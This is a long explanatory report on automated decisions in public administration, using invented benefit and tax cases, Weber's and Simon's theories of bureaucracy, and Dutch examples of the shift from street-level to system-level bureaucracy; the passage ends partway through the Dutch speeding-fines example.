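# Automated decision-making in public administration: human control, individual freedom and the common good

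## What is an automated administrative decision?

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public body about a particular person or firm. Examples include a tax bill, a refused building permit, a pension award and a traffic fine. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make such a decision, or to produce the score, flag or draft on which an official bases it. The practice is much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The mainframe behind Australia's pension payments contains about 40 years of coded rules, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*.

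Often the law settles the outcome once the office knows the facts. If every resident parent of a child under 16 has a right to child benefit, the office only has to find out who is resident, who the parent is and how old the child is. In other cases the law gives the decision-maker discretion, which is a choice between lawful outcomes. If a statute allows an office to waive a debt "in cases of hardship", two conscientious officials can lawfully decide the same case differently. Judgement about facts differs from discretion because the question has one right answer in law. For example, to decide whether two people who share a flat live as a couple, somebody has to weigh bank accounts and testimony. Both discretion and factual judgement are awkward to automate, because somebody must fix discretionary choices in advance and fit disputed facts into the fields of a form.

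A bank that refuses a loan also changes someone's life, and may use much the same software as a public body, but the applicant can try another bank. A public decision binds her whether she agrees or not, and there is no second benefits agency to go to. A public body may act only where a law gives it the power, so it has to be able to point to the rule and the facts behind each decision. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *The algorithmic administration*, adds that authorities hold sensitive personal data and that a cut in benefits can threaten a person's livelihood.

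### One claim, decided twice

In an invented case, Ana works part-time as a cleaner and rents a flat for 640 euros a month. The law, also invented, gives a tenant half her rent if her income last month was below 1,400 euros, and it allows the office to disregard income that is unlikely to recur. Ana normally earns 1,250 euros, but last month she earned 1,520 because she covered for a colleague who was ill.

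When a caseworker handles the claim, intake starts with a paper form on which Ana has left a box empty. The caseworker rings her, and Ana mentions the extra shifts in passing. For fact-finding, the caseworker checks three payslips, which show 1,250, 1,250 and 1,520 euros. When applying the rule, she uses her legal discretion to leave out the extra 270 euros. Ana's income then counts as 1,250 euros, which is under the limit, so the amount is half of 640 euros, or 320 euros. The notice states the amount, the legal provision, the reason for ignoring the extra pay, the caseworker's name and the deadline for an appeal. If the caseworker had refused, Ana could have asked for another official to review the file, and then gone to a tribunal.

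If software replaces the caseworker, the web form used at intake rejects empty boxes, so nobody rings Ana and her remark about the sick colleague never enters the file. (An office can automate only this stage. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, uses AI to identify claimants' attachments and convert them to the right format, and then benefit specialists take over.) For fact-finding, the software queries a national income register. This is quicker than using payslips, harder to cheat, and less paperwork for Ana, but it returns only a figure, 1,520, without the circumstances behind it.

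The largest change comes when the software applies the rule. It compares 1,520 with 1,400 and refuses the claim. The system's designers decided how to handle the clause about income that is unlikely to recur. They may have left it out, or replaced it with a fixed formula, such as the average of the last three months. Ana's average is 1,340 euros, so that formula would give her an award. They may instead have programmed the software to pass every case near the limit to an official. Their choice applies to every claimant in Ana's position. Scholars of administration call an agency that runs this way a system-level bureaucracy.

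The notice goes out within seconds. It can cite the exact figure and provision, but it can include only reasons that somebody wrote into the template beforehand. Kela's automated notices state that the decision was automatic, where the customer can learn more and how to appeal. The official's name disappears, but not only because of software. Kela also wants to remove the names of its human specialists from benefit decisions because of threats and harassment, while keeping a way to find out who decided.

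The appeal stage formally changes the least, since a person still hears the appeal. But for Ana, it is now the first time anyone reads her case, and it happens only if she asks for it.

### Full automation and decision support

Ana's refusal did not require an official to act, but many systems do. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if staff do nothing. A fully automated system still sends the letter, while with decision support the case waits until an official acts on the score, flag or draft.

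Official definitions differ. New Zealand's Law Commission (2026) uses "automated decision-making" for digital technology that assists a decision process, which covers nearly everything. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reserves the term for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations therefore classify their systems as "decision support". The ICO's definition is adequate for deciding who owes which legal safeguard, but it is too narrow for understanding how an office works, because a score that officials nearly always follow matters about as much as a decision.

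Finland's Administrative Procedure Act is more specific. Under the Act, a decision is automated if automated data processing produces the decision that concludes the matter, as Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support* explains. The Act permits this only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration or an official has already given it, and the person can demand a correction free of charge. *Adoption decision*, by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, sets out both conditions. In Finland, Ana's one-off earnings would probably prevent software from deciding her claim, at least until an official had considered them.

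In practice the two forms mix. Kela lets software award student aid when the award matches the application. It can also send the student a proposed decision, which becomes final without an official's signature unless the student asks for a review.

### Coded rules, scores and language models

Coded rules are the oldest kind of system and the simplest to follow. The system takes facts entered in fixed fields and produces an award, an amount or a refusal. The same facts always give the same result, and a programmer can trace that result to a line of code and, ideally, to a section of the statute. Officials approve the rules, handle cases the rules do not cover and answer appeals. Kela uses only coded rules for its fully automated decisions. Its published list, which includes child benefit and the maternity grant, rules out machine learning and statistical models and limits automation to cases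 in which the facts are beyond dispute.

Some refusals are also routine. Kela's software can deny social assistance, the benefit of last resort, to a claimant who has not sent in bank statements, if nothing else in the case prevents automation. It is undisputed that the statements did not arrive, but whether the claimant is poor remains open. Such a decision is routine in the reasoning it requires, but it can still leave someone without money for food.

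A coded rule may also run without anyone monitoring it. iTnews reported that an Australian audit found staff learn to trust the system's pension calculations and get little training in checking them by hand.

To build a statistical score, developers take past cases whose outcome they know, such as benefit claims that turned out to contain errors, and fit a model that relates the outcome to features of the claim. The model turns the features of a new claim into a number, and a claim whose number crosses a threshold gets a flag. An official then decides whether to investigate, which file to open first or which parcel to inspect. According to the ICO, the British government's register of algorithmic tools includes risk scoring for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and tools for child maintenance compliance. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), an analysis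 of the Canadian federal AI register, reports that the border agency scores low-value packages for risk and that the employment department uses a model to find insurance claims that a recalculation would not change, so that nobody has to recalculate them.

No statute contains the weights in such a model, and a score describes a group of similar cases, not the person in front of the official. Suppose one in fifty of all claims contains an error, compared with one in five of the claims the model flags. The model is then ten times better at finding errors than random selection, but four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. People who argue about risk scores often consider only one of these facts.

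Language models, the newest kind, learn from a very large body of writing to continue a passage plausibly, so they can summarise a file, extract data from a letter, answer a question about a manual or draft a decision with reasons. The official should check the draft against the file, correct it and sign it. If an agency let the model decide, the model would take the claim and the text of the rules and produce an outcome with reasons, and officials would see the case only on appeal. The reasons would read well even if they were not the ones that produced the outcome, a problem that coded rules do not have.

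Agencies are wary of this last step. Kela rules it out by banning machine learning in automated decisions. Similarly, Services Australia, the national benefits agency, says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it uses automation to speed up payments but does not use AI to process claims. Where AI assists with a task, it says, a human takes the final decision. The language-model tools that Das and colleagues describe mostly search, transcribe, summarise and convert documents. One, at the environment department, turns scanned permit papers into structured data.

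It is less clear how common each kind is. According to RegFollower's account of an OECD report, governments mostly use coded rules or established machine learning, and language models are less common. But in the Canadian register, departments report language technology and generative AI more often than any other capabilities, probably because the register includes many office tools. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in it serve internal efficiency and only about a fifth use personal information.

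### How widespread is it?

Official registers count systems, which is a poor guide to the number of decisions. One benefit calculator may settle more cases in a night than fifty chatbots handle in a year. The latest figures, which follow, have this limitation.

The United States government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting, and some comes from NASA, which listed 425 uses, according to a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by FedScoop. Because the total includes space science, which is not administrative decision-making, a closer measure is the number of "high-impact"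 uses, which must meet minimum risk-management standards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) puts that number at 445, about one in eight.

Canada's first federal register, from November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 bodies, with 39% in production and 44% in development. Das and colleagues criticise it for leaving out the human work around the tools. The British register had passed 100 systems by the same month, according to the ICO. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own list, which had 55 tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. In Australia, the information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised by statute to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed doing so, according to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom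 of Information Act*.

Finland offers better evidence on the share of decisions that are automated, though only secondhand. Software accounts for about 20% of Kela's decision-making so far, and a new system costing almost 600 million euros should raise that to about 80%, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an English version of Finnish easy-language news. Kela's accounts for 2025 show two million decisions on basic social assistance and ten million on medical reimbursements.

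An older estimate concerns how much government work could be automated, not how much already is. Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024), in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, identified 201 British central government services that involve a decision and estimated that they handle 143 million transactions a year. For each service, they read the public guidance, listed the tasks the office would have to perform, and labelled each task as routine or not. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least three quarters of its tasks were routine, and these services handled 84% of the transactions. Saving one minute on each of those transactions would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually.

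The 84% is best read as an estimate of how much paperwork surrounds decisions, because a service can pass the threshold on its routine tasks alone. The average service had about seven tasks. If six are filing and checking and the seventh is a judgement about eligibility, the service scores 86% and passes, although the seventh task may be the decision itself. Straub and colleagues also worked from published guidance without the agencies' help, and they had no measure of how much was already automated. Benefits and childcare were among the least automatable topics.

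### The promise and the charges

Public bodies hope that automation will make treatment faster, cheaper and more equal. Software does not build up a backlog, and it applies the rule to every claimant in the same way. The ICO lists quicker outcomes and greater consistency among the potential benefits, and cites an estimate by the British benefits ministry that its fraud-detection algorithms could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Services Australia handled 468.5 million claims in 2023–24, and its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) promises that automating repetitive work will give staff more time for people with complex needs. These are mostly the expectations of the bodies that buy and run the systems, but they are not unreasonable. If Ana had earned her usual 1,250 euros, software could have paid her the same day.

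Critics argue that automated decisions are dehumanised, because they treat a person as a set of data fields and nobody listens to her. They also argue that these decisions reduce individual freedom by subjecting people to a power they can neither understand nor effectively challenge. Finally, they argue that automated decisions damage public goods and the common good by weakening things that citizens share, such as trustworthy institutions and equal standing before the law.

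## What do Weber's and Simon's models of organisation say about automation?

The criticisms of automated decisions all assume something about how an office decides without software, and most of that background comes from two theories. Max Weber, a German sociologist who died in 1920, explained why modern states govern through offices, files and general rules. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained how people in such offices make decisions with limited time and knowledge. Simon also helped to found research on artificial intelligence, and his theory covers software directly. Weber compared the office to a machine, and much of today's criticism of automated government repeats his worries about officials.

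### Weber: government by general rules

Weber set out his account in *Economy and Society* (1921), which was not fully translated into English until 1968, according to Hurst (2019) in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*. Weber wanted to know why people obey. Some obey a ruler out of custom, and others out of devotion to an extraordinary leader. Under what he called legal-rational authority, people obey a command because it follows general, impersonal rules enacted by a recognised procedure. For example, a taxpayer owes money because the tax code requires it, and still owes it after the inspector who sent the bill has retired.

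Bureaucracy is the kind of administration that fits this authority. In Weber's description, abridged in *The Anthropology of the State*, each office has a fixed area of competence, and rules limit the force it may use. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. The work depends on written files. Officials have specialised training, treat the job as a full-time vocation and apply general rules that a newcomer can learn. They receive a salary and do not own their posts. Weber thought this important because officials in earlier states had often bought their office, or kept part of the taxes they collected, and so had a private interest in each case.

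Such an office does its business "without regard for persons", meaning that the applicant's rank and the official's liking or dislike for the applicant make no difference to the outcome. The official can still consider the applicant's circumstances where the law makes them relevant. Weber adds that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", by which he means that love, hatred and other personal feelings disappear from official business. He was contrasting this with a lord who granted favours to people he liked.

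Weber attributes the spread of these offices mostly to their technical advantages. They are faster, more precise and more continuous than part-time administration by local notables, and often cheaper for complicated work. He says the fully developed office compares with other kinds of administration as machine production compares with production by hand. Businesses wanted such offices because they needed to calculate in advance what the state would do.

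Weber even discussed the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and puts out a verdict with reasons at the bottom. Jurists of his day angrily rejected this picture, and Weber suspected that they did so because a consistently bureaucratic court would come fairly close to it. But he did not believe that officials only apply rules. Legislators sometimes tell a judge to treat a case individually, and administrators often have a purpose to pursue. Weber held that, at a minimum, "rationally debatable" reasons stand behind every official act. Either the case falls under a norm, or the official has weighed ends and means. In current terms, a statute can contain a conditional rule ("if the return is late, the fine is 400 euros") or a goal rule, which names interests for the official to weigh ("take account of the debtor's livelihood").

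Weber calls administration formally rational when officials decide by general rules and consider only the features specified in those rules. It is substantively rational when they judge the result by a value outside the rules, such as need or equality. These two standards often conflict. A fine of 400 euros for every late return treats a surgeon and a cleaner formally equally, but takes a far larger share of the cleaner's income. Weber thought that people without property gain little from formal equality before the law, and want courts and offices to even out life chances. He also thought that officials could do this only by deciding individual cases less formally and on ethical grounds, which would bring back some of the arbitrariness that general rules had removed.

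Weber also distinguished two kinds of rationality in action generally. Instrumental rationality means choosing effective means to a given end, whereas value rationality means acting on a commitment for its own sake. Calculation can improve the choice of means, but it cannot show which ends are worth having. Weber feared that people who became very good at calculation would gradually stop arguing about ends. English readers know this outcome as the "iron cage", though "a shell as hard as steel" is closer to his German. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, explain the cage as structures that nobody can escape and that reduce individual autonomy. They are less gloomy than Weber, and point out that a well-run bureaucracy can also leave people freer to pursue their private lives.

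Weber also worried about the power of officials over politicians. He compared a politician facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. Officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and war require some secrecy, but he thought officials defend the "office secret" far beyond what their work requires.

An established bureaucracy is also very hard to remove, because people depend on it and cannot improvise a replacement. It works for whoever controls the top, so an occupying army needs to replace only the senior officials. Bismarck had spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised to find that they carried on as usual after he resigned. Communications technology strengthens control from the top. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the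 local authorities. But every subject also received the right to complain directly by telegraph, which gave people a way to bypass local officials too.

### Simon: decisions by people with limited minds

Simon published *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. By the fourth edition, in 1997, he had added chapters of commentary but left the original text unchanged, according to the blog post *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019). Simon begins with the individual decision. Ideally, a rational person would list every alternative, work out all the consequences of each and compare them. Nobody can do this, because people lack the knowledge, attention and computing power, a limitation Simon called bounded rationality. People therefore "satisfice", which means they stop searching when they find an option that is good enough. The epigraph of *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo,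 2026) comes from Simon's description of people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize".

In Simon's theory, a decision-maker reaches a conclusion from factual and value premises. A factual premise, such as "this man earns 1,900 euros a month", is true or false. A value premise, such as "nobody should have to live on less than 500 euros a month after rent", states what ought to be the case. Evidence can refute only the factual premise. Somebody therefore has to add a value premise before any amount of data can produce a decision.

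In Simon's model, organisations influence decisions mainly by supplying their premises, through statutes, manuals, training, supervisors' instructions and staff loyalty. A caseworker who thinks she is using her own judgement may have taken nearly all her premises from the agency. Simon also held that elected lawmakers should settle the main value premises and experts should supply the facts, though he knew that most real decisions mix the two.

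*The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) distinguishes programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. Simon calls a decision programmed if it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision is new, poorly structured or important enough to need its own treatment. Most decisions lie somewhere between the two. Calculating child benefit is almost fully programmed, while deciding how to rehouse a flooded town is much less so. A clerk who follows a manual is also running a programme, so a programmed decision need not involve a computer. Simon expected computers to take over much nonprogrammed work as well, once researchers understood how people solve unstructured problems.

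In 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs and proved several theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Alexander (2022), in the student research paper *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Public Sector Decision Making*, concludes from it that a program can satisfice, or settle for a good-enough option, much as people do. In their next project, the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon treated solving a problem as finding a route from a starting state to a goal through permitted steps. Meyer and Werner (2024), in *Making Choices Rational*, explain that Simon wanted to treat an organisation's messy problems in the same way, by breaking them into well-structured pieces that a person or a machine could handle.

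By the 1970s Simon had concluded that attention was the scarcest resource in an office. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so more information leaves less attention for each item. The blog post *Designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018) quotes his advice to friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. His 1973 article "Applying Information Technology to Organization Design" made the same argument to public administrators. Agencies, he wrote, kept buying systems that produced more reports, when the bottleneck was their staff's capacity to read them. He argued that a good system would take in a great deal of information and pass on only what was needed for the decision.

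### A hardship exemption in both models

In an invented example, a tax office fines people 400 euros if their return is more than a month late. The statute lets the office waive the fine "if payment would cause serious hardship". Tomas, a self-employed joiner, files late and asks for a waiver. He earns 1,900 euros a month, pays 800 in rent and pays a neighbour 700 to look after his father. That leaves him 400 euros a month, the same amount as the fine. His arrangement with the neighbour is private and appears in no register.

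An official who read Tomas's letter might ask for the neighbour's receipts and waive the fine. But the office now gives these requests to software. Its designers defined serious hardship as having less than 500 euros a month after rent, and the software takes income and rent from official registers. The registers list Tomas's monthly income as 1,900 euros and his rent as 800, which leaves 1,100, so the software refuses his request.

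The office's gains from automation fit Weber's model of organisation. No official can waive the fine for a friend, or turn Tomas down because he was rude on the telephone. Two people with the same figures get the same answer, and if the office publishes the formula, Tomas can work out the result before he applies. The decision takes seconds and is based on a norm that anyone can check against the figures.

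The loss is in the kind of reason used to decide Tomas's case. Lawmakers had written a goal rule, which required the office to consider what the fine would do to this person, and the designers turned it into a conditional rule. Weber observed in a parenthetical remark that bureaucracies create obstacles to handling each case in the way that suits it best, and this rule is one for Tomas. Why the threshold is 500 euros and why only rent counts are the questions worth debating. They could once be debated in each case, but that debate has moved to a design meeting that Tomas did not attend and whose minutes may well be an office secret.

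Simon would first ask how the officials had actually been deciding. Suppose the office receives 20,000 waiver requests a year and has four officials, each with 1,500 hours to spend on them. That is 6,000 hours, or 18 minutes a request. In that time, an official looks for a payslip and a letter from a doctor or debt adviser, and decides on the first evidence that seems sufficient, rather than investigating hardship. Comparing the software with an official who phones every applicant would therefore make the old arrangement look better than it was.

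If software can settle 15,000 plain cases, the same four officials have 72 minutes for each of the other 5,000. This large gain is the best argument for automating such an office, but the software does not guarantee it. The office would have to keep all four officials, because one official alone would be back to 18 minutes a request. The sorting would also have to put Tomas among the 5,000. In this design, the extra attention goes to other people because he looks like a plain refusal on the registers.

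Simon's distinction between factual and value premises also helps to locate the mistake. The assumption that the registers show people's unavoidable costs is a factual premise, and it is false, as the office could discover by reading 200 refused requests in full. The 500-euro line is a value premise, so the office cannot learn from any sample whether it is right. The line also stays in the code until somebody changes it. If prices rise by a quarter in ten years, 500 euros will buy what 400 euros bought at the start, and the office will have become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

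### Where the two predictions differ

In Weber's model, automation would complete impersonal rule and strengthen its hold. He described the official as a small cog in a mechanism that only those at the top can start or stop. But that mechanism still depended on officials' obedience, which he thought even more important than the files. Software makes whoever controls it less dependent on the cooperation of staff, who can stall or resign.

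In Simon's theory, automation extends a limited mind, and the result depends on the premises built into the system and on what the office does with the time it saves. The theory therefore predicts no such trend. Two agencies could install the same software and end up with opposite results for people like Tomas. On this view, a bad outcome is a design fault that a careful agency can find and correct. Automation may make the correction easier, because changing one line of code changes every later decision, whereas retraining 400 caseworkers takes years and some of them will carry on as they did.

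Evidence from Australia bears on this disagreement. The benefits agency still has to document the decades of rules in its pension mainframe, so changing one line is not always easy in practice. Most of the agencies that the information regulator checked did not disclose that they automate decisions, which fits Weber's view of secrecy, although some of that silence may just be neglect. *Rule by Nobody*, an essay in the magazine Real Life that applies Weber to algorithms, describes how operators justify secrecy by saying that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. This is sometimes a good reason, for example to withhold the exact threshold of a fraud score, but it is a weak reason to hide from Tomas which of his costs count as hardship.

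Weber and Simon come close to agreeing about expertise. Caputo cites both for the view that complex problems require specialists, whom courts, parliaments and voters find hard to oversee. Alexander predicts that AI will move power within government towards technical staff, whom neither politicians nor the public can easily hold to account. Caputo hopes for the reverse, arguing that AI could let overseers query a large administrative record with little effort. This would in effect give judges and legislators some of the attention that Simon thought was scarce. His idea is still only a proposal, and overseers would need to trust a second system to check the first.

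Simon's theory is the better guide for designing or repairing a system because it helps locate faults, while Weber's better explains why an agency may leave a known fault uncorrected for years.

### Tax policy as an optimisation problem

Mökander and Schroeder apply Weber to a more ambitious use of software. They distinguish automating a policy, where people write the rule and software carries it out, from optimising one, where people state a goal and software searches for the rule. In their thought experiment, a country has broadly agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system set its taxes.

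The system would use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that score well. Policymakers would first write the goal as a formula, such as the Gini coefficient of income, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it. They would also decide which parts of the tax law the system may change, such as rates, exemptions and credits, and which data it may use. The system would then run experiments on real taxpayers, observe how they respond and keep revising the law. Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend this, but they cite existing research, including *The AI Economist*, a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, as evidence that it is technically conceivable.

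A policy can improve the Gini coefficient while making everyone poorer. If two people have incomes of 20,000 and 60,000 euros, their Gini coefficient is 0.25. If a policy reduces both incomes to 18,000 euros, the coefficient falls to 0, which is a perfect score. Mökander and Schroeder recognise this problem and suggest a constraint, such as John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Similar problems can arise with other formulas, because the method gives no weight to anything that people leave out of the formula and the constraints.

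The main argument concerns an automated system that works as intended. It would pursue one goal at the expense of others, including individual freedom. It would treat citizens as a source of revenue to adjust, overriding their sense that they owe taxes to one another. It would also learn how to change what taxpayers want. Weber held that calculation can supply means but not ends. But a system that shapes people's preferences affects their ends, and so undermines the idea that they determine their own lives. Governments already try to change preferences, for instance with tobacco taxes, but a minister proposes those taxes and voters can object to them. Nobody would have chosen the particular way the automated system influences taxpayers.

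The claim about citizens' obligations is weaker, since Mökander and Schroeder give no evidence that people would feel this way. They cite a study by Steinmo and D'Attoma, which found that people are more willing to obey laws and trust institutions where the rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied, as in Sweden, where most people file a tax return with a click on a phone. This suggests the opposite effect for ordinary automation. But a tax code that an algorithm keeps revising would not be clear or stable. Weber thought that firms needed to calculate what the state would do, and they could not do that if the tax rate were part of an experiment.

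Mökander and Schroeder also distinguish harms caused by systems that fail from harms caused by systems that work "too well". Better testing helps with a system that gets people's incomes wrong, but it does nothing for someone who objects to the goal. They argue that demands for fair, transparent and accountable AI can even make matters worse, because these demands rest on the same faith in calculation. This is in tension with the benefit they stress most, that optimisation forces a government to state its ends explicitly so that the public can debate them. Stating ends is a kind of transparency. The two claims are consistent only if the worry is about audits that measure how well a system pursues its goal without examining the goal itself.

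Ordinary automation has this benefit too. Before the tax office wrote down 500 euros, each official judged hardship by a private standard that Tomas could not have disputed. Mökander and Schroeder add that uneven enforcement has always softened the effect of laws. If an office fined every late filer, parliament might come to dislike the fine.

### A shared idea of what a decision is

Meyer and Werner begin from Simon and try to explain why AI and organisational theory fit together so easily. They use "elective affinity", Weber's term for two social phenomena that reinforce each other although their pairing was not inevitable. They claim that both fields adopted the same common idea of a decision, in which an individual compares the consequences of several options, aims for efficiency, solves a problem, acts on the answer and benefits from it. Simon is their main example because he worked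 in both fields. The idea then influences practice, because organisations that buy tools built on it start to treat their own decisions that way.

Researchers have described organisations quite differently. James March, who wrote a book on organisations with Simon, thought that people often follow a "logic of appropriateness" and ask what someone in their position should do in the situation. In the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen, problems, solutions and people circulate separately and meet when there is an opportunity to make a decision. A solution can therefore exist before its problem, as when an agency buys a prediction tool and then looks for a use for it. Niklas Luhmann thought that organisations mostly use rational reasons afterwards, to justify what they have chosen.

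Meyer and Werner draw on advertisements, a literature review and a case study. One vendor advertises AI as a remedy for the more than 180 cognitive biases it says people have. In the literature, they find similar expectations among public bodies, including Sweden's employment service and Danish authorities that introduced a tool to estimate the risk of child abuse. The case study is of a health insurer that is automating its reimbursement claims. Software reads the invoices and checks them against the contract with the doctors' association. A team leader said that new clerks used to spend months learning the contract but could now be fully operational within a week, because they need to look closely only when the software flags a problem. A clerk, however, described claims with missing information and odd abbreviations as complex puzzles.

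This case is weak support for a claim about two whole fields. It comes from an unfinished doctoral project, the figure of a week is a manager's estimate, and automated checking was still sporadic, so clerks were checking most claims themselves. But it reveals a problem for Simon's argument about attention. If software takes the routine claims, clerks are left with the difficult ones, which they probably learned to solve by handling routine claims for months.

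Parts of the description of Simon are also doubtful. The assumption that decision-makers pursue their own interests fits badly with *Administrative Behavior*, where officials come to identify with their organisation and adopt its aims. A coded benefit rule is also applied by matching a case to the rule, without comparing consequences, which is closer to March's logic of appropriateness and to Weber's subsumption under norms. The affinity that Meyer and Werner describe is more convincing for risk scores, and for the kind of optimisers Mökander and Schroeder imagine, than for the benefit calculators that make most fully automated decisions.

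### Where the models fail

Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type. He deliberately exaggerated certain features to create a clear standard for comparing real cases, not to describe or recommend a typical office. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, notes that later readers made his name a synonym for traditional bureaucracy, a usage that does not come from his writing. Showing that an automated agency differs from Weber's model proves little, because agencies without software differ from it too.

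Automation strengthens some features of Weber's model, namely general rules, written records and control from the top. The insurer's one-week training suggests that it also tends to weaken the role of the trained, full-time official, which Weber considered just as essential. The claim that system-level bureaucracy perfects legal-rational authority is therefore only partly right, because the office becomes more impersonal but fewer people in it understand the rules.

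Systems that learn from data are a harder problem for both theories. Suppose the tax office replaces its formula with a model trained on 30,000 past waiver requests. The model learns from the decisions officials made when they had 18 minutes for each file. If they usually refused people who sent no official document, even though no legislature or manager required one, the model will give Tomas a low score because he has only a neighbour's receipts.

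Under Weber's legal-rational authority, people obey an enacted rule. When an office decides cases by a model's score, there is no such rule to obey, even if a statute authorises the office to use the model. In some ways this resembles traditional authority, because the strongest justification for the score is that the office has usually decided similar cases the same way. Weber's argument for bureaucracy also required that both the office and applicants be able to calculate the result. With a model, the office can compute it for any applicant, but applicants cannot predict it.

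For Simon, the problem is that the premises are no longer written down anywhere. Meyer and Werner similarly contrast the explicit rules of the AI Simon worked on with current systems, which are harder to trace and correct. The most important value premise is now the choice of what the model should predict. It could predict what past officials decided, or who will fall behind with the rent after paying the fine, and a developer may choose between them based on which data are available. A model trained on past decisions also reproduces the officials' satisficing, including the shortcuts they took only because they were short of time.

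In the hardship case, a language model could read Tomas's letter, identify the payments to the neighbour and propose a waiver with reasons, so it need not ignore facts that have no field on a form. Weber's requirement of debatable reasons would still apply. To check whether the stated reasons produced the proposal, an office could delete the mention of the neighbour from the letter, run the case again and see whether the proposal changes.

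## Who holds discretion once the software decides?

Weber and Simon both described officials as working mostly from rules and premises supplied by others. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky examined how what he called street-level bureaucrats apply such rules. These are public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal with citizens directly and have discretion over their cases. They have more cases than time, and the rules are often vague or contradictory, so they develop routines for which questions to ask, whose story to check and when to let something go. Lipsky argued that these routines, repeated over thousands of cases, are in effect the public policy that citizens get.

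Lipsky also thought that machines could not replace these officials, because their work needs human judgement that nobody can program (quoted in De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021, *Automation and discretion*). But Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described agencies where machines already had replaced them. They limited this claim to large "decision-making factories", which settle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would ever hold for teaching, nursing or policing.

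They distinguish three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides the case and a computer at most keeps the record. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through fixed electronic forms and the software does most of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles a routine case from beginning to end, and an official looks at it only if the citizen complains or objects. Their comparison looks like this, in slightly simplified wording:

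| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Supports staff | Leads the work | Decisive |
| Its functions | Recording data | Assessing cases, as on an assembly line | Carrying out and controlling the process, communicating with citizens |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
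| Organisational boundaries | Strict towards other organisations | Strict internally and towards other organisations | Fluid internally and towards other organisations |
| Law | Open, with ample discretion and a single legal framework | Detailed, with little discretion and a single legal framework | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying it out, and exchange between areas of law |

As the last row shows, the law becomes more detailed along with the software. In both Dutch cases, a new statute accompanied the change.

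### Student grants and speeding fines

In the early decades of Dutch student grants, officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. The education ministry saw a grant more as a favour than a right. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept no proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Many officials knew their students, and some telephoned them to ask how they were getting on. Officials also decided that a woman should get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

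Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officials' decisions. Bovens and Zouridis explain that the computers' role kept growing because an office that automates one step has to standardise the steps before it. Before a computer can print a standard letter, somebody has to define the categories of decision. Staff can then use those categories to assess most cases by a standard method. The method determines what information the office needs, so the office can collect exactly that information on a form. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

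The Student Finance Act of 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Staff now typed in forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person considered the application only if the student formally objected. Students complained a lot, and the staff did conveyor-belt work. After a reorganisation in about 1996, the typists' jobs began to disappear too, because students entered their own data and the software took the rest from the tax authorities and the municipalities.

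Speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a police officer stopped the car and spoke to the driver. If the driver made the right impression, the officer could just give a warning. Otherwise the officer wrote a ticket, which was legally an offer to settle, so a driver who paid avoided prosecution. If he did not pay, a public prosecutor reassessed the case. The prosecutor usually proposed a higher amount, but could also lower it or drop the case. Finally, the case could go to a judge. The officer, the prosecutor and the judge could each ask why the driver had been speeding and whether he had put anyone in danger.

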